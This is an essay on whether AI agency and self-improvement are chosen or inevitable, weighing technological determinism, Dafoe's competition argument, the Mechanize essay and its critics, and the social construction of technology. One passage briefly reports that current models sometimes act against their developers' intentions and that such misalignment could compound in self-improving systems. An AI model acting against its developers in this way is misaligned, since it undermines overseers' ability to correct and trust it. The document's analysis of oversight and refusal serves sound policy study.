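# Are dangerous AI properties chosen or inevitable? Determinism, social construction and technological momentum

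## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

The question of whether people choose their technologies or merely receive them is older than AI, and historians and sociologists of technology have given three main answers. Technological determinists hold that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Proponents of the social construction of technology hold the opposing view, that social groups with their own problems and interests settle what form a technology takes. The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a third answer, technological momentum, in which society shapes a technical system while it is young, but the mature system resists change and shapes society in turn. In AI, the dispute matters most for agency and self-improvement, two properties that many researchers consider dangerous. A system has agency if it acts on its own towards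 a goal. Self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI. If engineers are free to leave these properties out, somebody is responsible for putting them in; otherwise, asking engineers to refuse is mostly futile.

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, argued in *The future of AI is already written* that developers face a false choice between creating agents that take over entire jobs and tools that help people do them (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They think agents that replace workers are so much more useful than tools that someone will build the agents, and the rest of us can only hurry the process or wait for others to begin it. The founders have a commercial interest in this conclusion (their essay closes with an invitation to apply for engineering jobs), but that does not make it wrong.

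Many people with no such interest talk the same way. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), an essay in the magazine Technology and Society, uses Senator Bernie Sanders as its example. Sanders wants shorter working weeks and higher taxes on the rich in response to AI, yet he describes AI itself as an outside force to which society must react. Academic specialists mostly reject that picture in favour of social shaping. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from loose use of words such as "agent" and "inevitable".

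### Agency and self-improvement come in degrees

An AI system has agency to the extent that it takes actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares two financial programs, one that only recommends trades and one that carries out transactions worth millions on its own. The first is what the literature calls tool AI, a system that answers or advises and leaves every action to a person. The second is an AI agent, which takes a series of actions with little or no human approval of each step. Many systems fall somewhere between, such as a program that prepares an order and waits for the user to approve it.

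*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) splits the idea further. It reserves "agency" for the capacity to carry out an intended action, which depends on the tools a system can use, and "autonomy" for how far its designers let it run without the user. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy. Most writers use the two words interchangeably, and "agency" in the broad sense covers both. The distinction still matters because a developer who wants less agency in the broad sense can remove tools or add supervision, and these choices have different drawbacks.

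The worry about agency is that people have less chance to catch a system's mistakes before they do harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that a system can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less often or less firmly. If a system recommends a sale, a person can review the recommendation before anything is sold, but if it sells on its own, the sale has already happened by the time anyone reviews it. Less oversight also makes it harder to stop a system from acting on a goal its developers did not intend.

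Self-improvement also ranges from mild to extreme. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that between 2023 and 2025 the company's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the output into their text editors. This is a mild case of AI helping to build better AI, and few people would worry about it. In the extreme case, a system designs and trains its own successor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the same range in terms of the research process, from AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. None of this requires a single program to rewrite its own code. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that very capable machines could design more capable ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that his idea concerned a feedback process, and people, agents and automatic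 tests can all take part in one.

The points along the range differ mainly in who checks the work. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three arrangements. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic test scores the changes and people audit the results. In the third, a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers they survey, a person still does the auditing. Even so, practice inside the leading companies has changed a great deal. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work, although people still set the priorities and judged the results.

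Chan and colleagues point out that self-improvement may speed up research on capabilities more than research on safety, because automated research depends on measurement and safety is harder to measure. Human understanding may also fall behind as fewer people do the work by hand. Anthropic adds that present models act against their developers' intentions in rare cases, and that this misalignment could compound as models build their successors.

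### Four routes into a system

How much freedom a developer has to leave a property out depends on how it would otherwise get in.

The most direct way to choose a property is to aim for it. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, reported on time that it had one, and named March 2028 as the date for a full automated researcher. A company that sets a target date for a feature can hardly treat the feature as something that just happened. Its managers can refuse the feature by deciding to drop the goal, along with the training and staff time devoted to it. They would then give up whatever they expected to gain.

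Developers can also add agency after training with ordinary software. Chen and colleagues call this software the harness, which includes the instructions, tool definitions, memory and stopping rules around a model. By their definition, a model is an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls the same model once for an answer. Feng and colleagues show how much autonomy can vary by sketching designs at five levels, all with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic effects of generative AI). The designs range from one where the user plans everything and calls on the program for help to one where the user only observes. A developer can avoid adding agency this way by leaving out the loop, or limit it by making the program stop for approval. This takes little effort, but it doesn't prevent anyone else with access to the model from writing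 their own harness.

A by-product is much harder to refuse. Companies train models to program because customers pay for programming, and much of AI research is writing code, running it and finding out why it failed. Making the product better for customers therefore also makes it a better research assistant, whether or not anyone wants that. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic describes a progression of this kind, in which improvements to the chatbot led to better coding agents and then better autonomous agents, with self-improvement the likely next step. A developer who objects to the by-product can either give up some of the intended skill, which means a worse product, or train the skill and block particular uses afterwards. Anthropic did the latter with its model Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards extend to the development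 of frontier language models. The ability remains in the model, however, and can be used if the safeguards fail.

Finally, outsiders can add a property that the model's maker left out. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, built the first version of the personal agent OpenClaw in an hour (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*). The program connects a language model to the user's messaging services and acts as an assistant. When OpenClaw was two months old, it had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like, according to the programmer Willison. A company that wants to prevent such additions has to act in advance, by keeping the model on its own servers, writing terms of use and watching for breaches. Once it has published the model for anyone to download, it can do little to prevent them.

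### Kinds of refusal, and who does the refusing

Refusal here means a developer's decision not to build or release a feature, or to limit or delay it, when the developer could build it and would profit from it. This excludes a laboratory that lacks the computing power to train an automated researcher, and a company that drops a feature because no customer wants it.

Not building is the strictest kind of restraint. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and ask developers to stop short of full autonomy. A developer who declines to release something may still build and use it. Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general access and offered it to certain customers, while its own staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Withholding a model could keep a dangerous ability from the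 public, but it does not hold back self-improvement, which takes place inside the company. Limiting means releasing a feature with some of its uses blocked. Anthropic did this when it released one model in two forms and barred the general one, Fable 5, from high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI chose delay in the summer of 2026, when it suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security and monitoring.

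An engineer, a company, a country or the world as a whole can make any of these decisions, and much confusion comes from switching between these levels without noticing. For example, a company that judged the personal agent too risky in 2025 could have sold a plain chatbot instead, so for that company the feature was optional. But any programmer could buy access to capable models, one man built a first version in an hour, and no agreement or law prevented it. Under those conditions somebody was going to build one, so for the world the feature was close to unavoidable. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported in February 2026 that Steinberger was joining OpenAI to work on its products, so even a laboratory without such a program might soon have had to compete with one.

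The two descriptions of the personal agent are equally correct. Someone who says "we could simply not build this" and someone who says "it will be built regardless" may both be right, if the first means one company and the second means everybody. This report therefore distinguishes unilateral refusal, by one developer alone, from joint refusal, by several under an agreement or a law. Anthropic writes that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who is in front. A joint pause would accomplish more, but it needs several laboratories in several countries, each able to verify that the others have stopped.

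### What "inevitable" claims

A feature is inevitable if it arrives whatever people do, or at least whatever they might realistically do. Calling a feature inevitable is therefore a far stronger claim than calling it likely. Barnett and colleagues move from one claim to the other when they write that AIs which replace human labour "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable." A competitive advantage is a reason to expect such systems, but it does not show that no law, agreement or change of mind could keep them from being built.

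Whether a development is inevitable is a separate question from how soon it could happen, since an inevitable one could still be centuries away. Anthropic, for example, says full self-improvement is not inevitable but could come before most institutions are ready.

Whether an adoption or a refusal lasts is a separate question. People can adopt a feature and later abandon it, and a refusal can hold for decades and then fail. Barnett and colleagues say that bans only delay what is coming. But if every refusal that has held so far counts as a delay, no historical record, however long, could count against their claim. Delay can also be what the refuser wants. Anthropic, for example, would welcome the option of a slowdown because it would give alignment research and society time to catch up.

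The opposite word, "contingent", can also mislead. A feature is contingent if it would have been absent or different had people chosen differently or events gone differently, but it may still be very hard to remove now. In early 2025 Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged, and by May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The company could have gone more slowly at any point. To go back today, it would have to give up much of its speed and rely on engineers, one of whom reported having written no code for about five months. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists path dependence and lock-in among the processes that shape how societies take up AI. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on early events, because each adoption makes the next of the same kind more attractive. Jedlička also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology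 opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. In this picture people choose twice, first when somebody invents a thing and again when others adopt it. Reversing the adoption later is a separate step, and usually the hardest.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help bring it about. The essay in Technology and Society gives the example of the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. The warning helped start the American bomb project, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. An engineer who is sure that a rival will build a feature has a reason to build it first, and the rival may be reasoning the same way. So when two companies build the same thing and each explains that the other was about to, their explanations are poor evidence that it was inevitable.

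### Three tests

Better evidence has to come from what developers did, and three questions sort it.

*Do developers arrive at the same feature at about the same time without copying one another?* If they do, the technical groundwork and demand probably matter more than any particular person's decision. Barnett and colleagues rely on cases like aluminium smelting, where Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process in 1886. In AI, copying is hard to rule out. Companies study one another's products and hire the people who made them, so a cluster of similar launches may show only imitation.

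*Does its form vary with who builds it and for whom?* Agents might appear everywhere and still differ in what they may do without being asked. If so, people have a say over the form agents take, even if they have none over whether agents exist. The five designs that Feng and colleagues sketch show that a single model permits this variety. Whether the variety survives once the designs compete for users can only be learned from which products people keep using.

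*When someone refuses, does the refusal last, and what does that depend on?* We learn more from why a refusal collapsed than from the fact that it did. If a company gives way because a rival has launched the feature it refused, competition is the likely cause, and an agreement binding both companies might have held. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it also warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. If the company gives way because its customers and its own staff can no longer work without the feature, an agreement with rivals would not have helped, and the company would have had to refuse earlier, before they came to depend on it.

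## Technological determinism: the case that dangerous features come whatever engineers choose

If technological determinists are right, an engineer who refuses to build a dangerous feature changes little except who builds it and perhaps when. Few scholars defend technological determinism by name. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, reviewed 60 references to it for a 2015 article. Of the 25 that passed judgement on it, 76 percent were critical, and he concluded that "technological determinism" is mostly a term critics use. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, wrote that science and technology studies have "conclusively rejected" the idea. But they define it as the belief that technology alone shapes society, which hardly anyone holds, and the determinists worth answering make weaker claims.

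### A fixed order of invention

The economist Robert Heilbroner wrote the classic statement of the moderate version of technological determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. He split this into two questions: whether technologies follow one another in a fixed order, and whether a technology forces a particular kind of society on the people who use it.

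He thought technologies develop in a fixed order, so that a society could not reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, which suggests that they work along a common frontier. Technology also seldom leaps ahead. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. He also believed that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead, which would make little sense if inventions arrived at random.

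Heilbroner admitted that none of this was proof, and that any sequence can look necessary in hindsight. So he also gave reasons to expect technologies to appear in a particular order. Engineers cannot apply knowledge that nobody has, and they depend on what other industries can make. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. To build one that produced power economically, James Watt and Matthew Boulton needed large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and even then they struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Such skill depends on specialised industries, which take a long time and a lot of capital to build.

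Computing power plays a similar part in AI. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe said that researchers understood how to train neural networks by gradient descent (adjusting the network in small steps to reduce its errors) long before computing was cheap enough for the method to have much effect. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, somebody was very likely to discover how useful the method was. Such a breakthrough cannot come much before the computing is available and is unlikely to come much later.

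To show that inventions are not random, Heilbroner quotes in a footnote S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying, at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. Inventors evidently work on the same problems. But if there are 21 ways to fly, the goal of flying did not determine which kind of machine they built.

Heilbroner was more cautious about whether technology determines society. A steam-powered factory needs workers who turn up when the machinery starts, and supervisors to coordinate them. But the Soviet Union had much the same industrial base as the capitalist countries, so he thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner also accepted that rewards steer invention. Manufacturers in France and then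 England introduced interchangeable parts, but the system didn't catch on in either country because it lacked government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

He called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James, and applied it only to a particular historical period. He argued that technology seems to arrive from outside in societies where markets or production targets spread every improvement and the institutions that might guide it are still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. Stronger institutions could not change the order in which inventions appear, such as the steam-mill after the hand-mill, but they might well decide how people used them.

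### Competition as the driving force

Heilbroner did not explain in much detail why a group that dislikes a technology cannot simply do without it. Dafoe tries to explain this with military-economic adaptationism, a proposal that comes out of his effort to separate the claims that critics lump together as determinism.

Some older writers treated technology almost as an agent. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", and Jacques Ellul of *la technique*, a pressure towards whatever works that coerces people's choices. Another claim is that people build their political aims into things, as when planners gave Paris long, straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach riots. Langdon Winner warned of drifting on a sea of unintended consequences. Another idea, technological momentum, is the inertia of systems already built. Some scholars also point to long trends that seem to continue whatever anyone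 decides. In the interview, Dafoe mentions the steady rise in transistors per chip and the return of the German and Japanese economies to their pre-war paths within a decade of the Second World War.

These claims have quite different implications for an engineer. If builders can put their politics into a boulevard, designers have a lot of power. If nobody can foresee consequences, refusing a feature is a gamble, but so is building it. It is mainly the long trends that make refusal look futile, and a trend needs a cause. (Some may be partly of our own making, since companies that can forecast a trend can also plan to meet it.)

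Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technology, in reply to historians who say that technology merely opens a door. When a new capability appears, every group can at first use it, ignore it or forbid it. Then one group uses it to gain an advantage, such as cheaper goods or better weapons, and begins to take customers, money or territory from the rest. The others must adopt it too or keep losing resources to that group. Either way the capability spreads, because the holdouts adopt it or shrink, even if nobody wants the overall result.

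The competition need not actually take place, either. Dafoe thinks that governments and companies imagine what a rival could do to them and adapt in advance, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes. He calls this vicarious selection. It extends his theory to peaceful times but makes the theory harder to test, because an executive who adds a feature out of fear of competitors behaves the same way whether or not the fear is justified. Dafoe concedes that an observer could just as well attribute this behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness.

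Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered everyone who could make firearms in one place and paid them to stop, and over roughly two centuries the country lost the technology. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, after which Japan's new rulers set out to learn all they could about Western industry. Japan had made a real choice about guns, but it lasted only until a stronger power challenged it. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had protected Japan, and that a people on the Asian steppe would have had far less time. Dafoe went looking for a community that had defied competitive pressure, and he says few cases are so clean. Japan is therefore good evidence that such pressure can override a society's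 choice about technology, but it is little guide to how often that happens.

The Japanese case also suggests how freedom and constraint can coexist. Dafoe compares historians of technology to scientists studying water. Those who watch the surface closely see correctly that wind and thrown stones make waves. Someone who records water levels around the world also notices correctly that they follow the Moon, even before anyone can explain why. Similarly, scholars tend to find choice when they study individual decisions and constraint when they study centuries. An engineering team's decision about whether its agent should ask before spending money settles that agent's design, but over ten years and fifty companies, the designs that lose customers may still disappear.

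On AI, Dafoe is neither fatalistic nor very hopeful. People worried about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He suggests that without them it might have come two years later, because an assistant that misbehaves is a poor product and customers would have demanded a fix. He also expects general systems to "win out" over narrow ones, since the best language model for poetry is often the best for email as well. But he describes artificial general intelligence as a vast set of possible systems, and thinks it matters which abilities arrive first. An AI that is superhuman at materials science and clumsy with people would pose different problems from one with the opposite strengths. He wants safety researchers to look for work that market incentives won't produce in time.

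### The argument that agents are inevitable

Barnett and colleagues leave much less room than this. Their essay on the future of AI comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

- Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so technologies arrive in a largely fixed order.
- Once the groundwork exists, independent inventors and even isolated societies soon arrive at the same technologies.
- Bans fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides.
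- AI agents that do whole jobs will outcompete tools that help people do them.
- Therefore such agents are inevitable.

Luke Drago stresses that the founders of Mechanize have a commercial interest in this conclusion. He observes in *Technocalvinism* (2025) that Calvin preached predestination and still worked to convert people, and that Marx called the revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to start it. He thinks nobody would have to recruit for automation if it were really inevitable. This argument is unfair to Mechanize, because a person can believe that something is bound to happen and still want it sooner or want a share of the profits, and the founders openly want it sooner. Drago has a competing interest himself, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models meant to serve one user each.

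### What the order of invention leaves open

Inventions build on one another, so some cannot come before others, but this does not determine which of the several possible inventions people will make next. Drago gives the example of weapons and defences, where nobody has to build a bigger arrow before building a bigger shield. He also argues that people have often sped up technologies on purpose. Governments paid for solar and wind power while it was uncompetitive, and the United States reached the Moon long before there was any ordinary economic reason to go.

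Dafoe is sympathetic but thinks such steering is difficult. Someone has to see two workable paths before others in the market do, which is hard because anyone who could reliably spot the next workable technology could profit from it. They then have to predict where each path leads. He doubts that people can usually do either. But his own example suggests that small shifts can still matter. If safety researchers brought a training method forward by two years, the change would be modest in the history of technology but possibly large for people trying to control a system that improves every few months.

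The order of invention explains very little about agency. An agent and a tool can differ only in the harness around the same model, so they share nearly all their prerequisites. The technical groundwork alone therefore cannot explain why developers move from one to the other.

### How much simultaneous invention proves

Barnett and colleagues support their claim about independent inventors with two cases besides aluminium smelting. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office for nearly identical telephones. They also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining.

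Such cases are good evidence that an individual inventor is replaceable. If Bell had stayed at home that day, people would still have had telephones. The cases are much weaker evidence about whether a whole society is free to decline an invention, because the paired inventors drew on the same science and worked in industrial economies with the same demands. A list of successes also can't show how often possible inventions get made, because nobody can count the ones that no one made. Merton's rule, meanwhile, treats every case that does not fit as the one that needs explaining.

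Isolated societies make a better test, and Barnett and colleagues compare two. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, after some 10,000 years of separation, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated agriculture, street grids, currency, monumental buildings and professional armies. Drago replies that they selected only the similarities. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but used no carts, even though the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. This is usually explained by a lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that people can push them, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs.

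The blogger senyakk defends convergence in *human agency at stake*, a reply to Ilija Lichkovski, who had argued that technological paths diverge because a few people and events have an outsized effect on history. One of Lichkovski's examples is movable type, which Chinese printers had centuries before Gutenberg but which transformed Europe first, because an alphabet needs so few pieces of type. Senyakk sees this as convergence, because the script affected how long printing took to spread, but the world did end up printing, and digital type now handles Chinese characters with ease. Cornelius Drebbel's submarine of 1620 likewise found little use for nearly two centuries, because the supporting industries did not exist, but navies eventually adopted submarines.

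The two sides are partly talking about different lengths of time. If a technology arrives three hundred years late, senyakk can still treat its arrival as convergence, while Lichkovski can point to the delay. Someone deciding whether to delay a dangerous AI system cares mostly about the length of the delay. But it is easy to overstate the power of a few individuals. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false and may have prevented a nuclear war. His judgement greatly affected how people used nuclear weapons but did not affect whether the weapons existed.

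A determinist might set aside the societies without wheels as not really technological. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas looks for a principled way to draw that line and does not find one. If we define real civilisations as those with stone monuments and standing armies, it is circular to be impressed that they all had both. If we define them by the great works they left behind, we exclude people who built in wood, like the makers of a tower near modern Peshawar that stood at least 400 feet high until lightning burned it down. The criterion he takes most seriously is whether a society helped prepare the industrial revolution, but historians disagree so much about its causes that this criterion excludes very little.

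Maas is right that we should not discard inconvenient evidence, but his criticism does less damage to Heilbroner, who limited his claim to Western society since about 1700 and gave a reason for the limit. In a later essay, which Maas quotes, Heilbroner wrote that an "economic force field" guides technical change under capitalism, so its path is easier to trace in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. AI companies work within that force field, so the llama example has limited relevance to them. But a determinist who defends the claim this way has accepted that the pressure comes from economic institutions, which people have changed before, rather than from the nature of invention.

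### Bans and substitutes

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have successfully refused some technologies. They argue that societies could refuse nuclear power because it had substitutes, and human cloning because its benefits would take decades to arrive. By contrast, they note that nuclear weapons and encryption spread despite efforts to contain them, that Catholic monarchies failed to control the printing press, and that Britain could not stop smugglers from taking designs for industrial machinery abroad.

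Some of these examples fit the argument badly. Britain used its industrial machines heavily while trying to keep them from everyone else, and the monarchs who licensed printers wanted to control the press, not return to copying by hand. Both cases show how hard it is to monopolise or censor a useful technology, but not what happens when everyone capable of building something agrees not to. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a legal affairs site, states have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many people had thought inevitable, including weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft. Each case would have to be examined separately to tell whether the state refused something valuable or dropped a weapon because it worked badly.

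Drago's sharper complaint is that the claim narrows as the essay goes on. At first, the claim is that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist. In the discussion of bans, it covers only technologies with a decisive advantage. If we then judge how decisive the advantage was by whether people resisted the technology, nothing could prove the claim wrong. A determinist can avoid this problem by first estimating the advantage, for example from what generals or investors expected at the time, and then looking at what happened. The essay doesn't do this for any past technology.

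Drago also doubts that the availability of substitutes is fixed. Coal had no good competitor until governments and investors spent heavily on developing one. If that is typical, people who want to refuse a dangerous technology are not limited to existing alternatives, but they may have to start paying for a better one long before it can compete.

### Agents against tools

The last premise matters most, because it is the only one specifically about agency. Barnett and colleagues illustrate it with cleaning. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room, but the person still has to be there. A robot can do the whole job alone, and a factory can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. The essayist Gwern Branwen had made a similar argument in 2016.

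Drago replied in October 2025 that AI tools were already producing value while agents struggled. That point has dated quickly, given how much work OpenAI's researchers now hand to agents. His longer-term argument is that individuals who want help keeping their jobs outnumber companies that want to replace them, so toolmakers might sell more, learn faster and bring their costs down, as makers of solar panels did. Some narrow systems, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, are also very useful without replacing anybody. But Drago recognizes that the market for tools may not last, because people who lose their jobs to agents can no longer pay for tools to compete with them. He therefore wants investment in tools now.

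The cleaning example also leaves out the cost of mistakes. Anyone can see at a glance whether a room is clean, and a badly cleaned room does little harm. Mistakes by an agent that moves millions of dollars can be harder to spot and far more expensive, and a firm liable for them may find a human reviewer worth the salary. So the advantage of removing people from the work depends on how easily someone can check the result and on who is liable for errors, and legislators can change who is liable. As agents become more reliable, reviewers will catch fewer errors and paying for them will be harder to justify, which supports Barnett and colleagues' argument in the long run. Their premise probably holds first where errors do little harm and checking is easy. Unfortunately, that describes a good deal of AI research, where an automatic test can often score an experiment within hours.

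### The outline and the details

If all four premises are true, Barnett and colleagues have shown that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". The implications for safety depend heavily on how much variation "roughly" allows. The cleaning example leaves open whether the robot stops when told to, keeps a record of what it did or asks before throwing things away. Two worlds with automated cleaners could differ on all these points, and people might be far safer in one than in the other.

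Some people who accept most of the determinist picture say the same. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist compares automation to the end of the British Empire. Britain was bound to lose its colonies, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, senyakk holds that automation is inevitable, but that where and how fast people deploy it, and for whose benefit, are not.

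This does not hold for every detail. If a safeguard makes an agent slower or more expensive than its rivals, Dafoe's mechanism applies to the safeguard as well as the agent. Keeping a record of past actions adds almost no expense, and customers may want it. Requiring a person to approve each step is very expensive, because the product was meant to make that person unnecessary. The determinist case is strongest for expensive safeguards, which may be the ones that matter most.

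The word "roughly" makes the claim even harder to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any difference as a detail. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, conclude that the prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change. That description is fair when nobody commits to particulars, but evidence can settle part of the dispute once someone names a feature, says how large its advantage is and gives a time by which rivals should have it.

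### Whether AI companies arrive independently

A determinist might look for such evidence in how AI companies release similar products within months of each other. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022, and that short gap fits Dafoe's idea of a window.

But AI companies, unlike Hall and Héroult, learn from one another. Google published its design for the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and other developers built on it. Drago adds that the current investment boom followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which most people inside the company did not expect to succeed. Showing that a competitor developed its chatbot independently would require project records from before that release, which companies seldom publish. Even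 then, both teams would probably have read the same papers and bought the same chips.

Copying is evidence against the idea that technologies appear whenever their prerequisites exist, but it fits Dafoe's account well, since he thinks capabilities spread when developers imitate successful rivals. The difference matters to anyone considering whether to refuse to build a feature. If several teams are about to develop it independently, one team's refusal will delay it by almost nothing. If the others are waiting to see whether it proves worthwhile, the first developer's refusal could delay them all, and keeping a success quiet might also help.

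### What a determinist should expect to find

Heilbroner's followers and Dafoe's should disagree about whether developers arrive at the same feature without copying each other. If inventions come in a fixed order, as Heilbroner's followers hold, laboratories with little contact should each develop agents and automated research within a few years of the necessary computing power becoming available. Evidence that many teams had the means for a long time but only one thought of using them would count against this view. Dafoe's mechanism requires only that competitors quickly adopt a feature once one developer has profited from it.

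Both should expect agents to vary in form at first, then become more alike wherever the differences affect cost or performance. Differences that affect neither, such as an agent's tone of voice, could last indefinitely. Both should also expect approval steps that slow the work to shrink or disappear within a few years, except where customers or courts insist on them. If slow, closely supervised agents kept a large share of an open market after faster ones had become equally reliable, that would count against any form of determinism.

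If determinism is right, a company that refuses a feature on its own will hold out only while the feature gives its rivals little advantage, or while something shields it from them, as the sea shielded Japan. It will give in soon after a competitor starts to win its customers. Under Dafoe's theory, a joint refusal can last if it includes everyone who could profit by breaking it. Barnett and colleagues expect even a joint refusal to fail when the advantage is large enough. The strongest evidence against both views would be a developer that went without a lucrative feature for years while its rivals had it, and lost neither its customers nor its place at the frontier.

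## Social construction: the case that groups of people decide what a technology becomes

Sociologists who study the social construction of technology think that groups with different problems argue over a technology until one form satisfies enough of them. They think the technology would have turned out differently if other groups had taken part or the argument had gone another way. Determinists mostly assume that people agree on what makes one design better than another, but these sociologists think that agreement needs explaining. If the sociologists are right, engineers who want to keep a dangerous feature out of AI have more room to do so than determinists allow, at least while the argument is still going on.

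### How the bicycle got its shape

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) sets out the standard method, which Pinch and Bijker borrowed from sociologists of science. Those sociologists try to explain accepted and rejected theories in the same way, instead of saying that some were accepted because they were true. Similarly, a historian cannot explain a machine design's success by calling it the best, because people only came to regard it as the best during the events the historian is trying to explain.

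Their main example is the bicycle. In the 1880s nobody could have said which design was the main line of development. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 failed commercially, while manufacturers sold some of the modified high-wheelers that now look like curiosities. In hindsight the Bicyclette looks like an obvious ancestor of the modern bicycle because it had a fairly low front wheel and a chain driving the rear one, which makes it easy to tell the history as a straight line from the penny-farthing through the Bicyclette to the modern machine.

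The method begins by identifying the relevant social groups, which are sets of people or organisations who attach the same meaning to an artefact. The penny-farthing's keenest riders were young men "of means and nerve" who rode for sport. Women were not supposed to ride it. In 1885 a magazine told one young lady that riding a bicycle was not sinful in itself, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Older men thought the machine dangerous, because the rider sat almost directly above the front wheel and went over the handlebars if the wheel hit a stone. People who never rode could also form a relevant group, such as the anti-cyclists who threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels.

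The next step is to show interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups see different things in the same artefact and want different designs. Young athletes valued a high wheel for its speed. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn, and manufacturers responded with machines like the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, which had a 56-inch front wheel. Women and elderly men worried that they would fall badly from such a height, so designers who had them in mind lowered the wheel, moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front. Other solutions were social. For example, riding would be easier for women if people stopped objecting to them wearing trousers instead of skirts.

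Eventually the argument reaches closure, and people take one form of the technology for granted. Pinch and Bijker stress that closure does not require anyone to solve the original problem, as long as the groups concerned regard it as solved. An advertisement for a bicycle called the Facile promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were hazards.

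Closure can also happen when people redefine the problem, as they did with the air tyre. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, which was worse on small wheels. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity, and one reviewer expected it to be hard to keep inflated and liable to slip on mud. The public thought it looked ridiculous, and sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not consider vibration a problem. When a racing bicycle with air tyres came onto the track, spectators laughed until it outpaced every rival. Handicappers soon had to give the high-wheelers a considerable start, and before long every serious racer used air tyres. Racers and the public had accepted the tyre as a way to go faster. By 1898, nineteen years after the Bicyclette, everyone understood a "safety bicycle" to have low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres.

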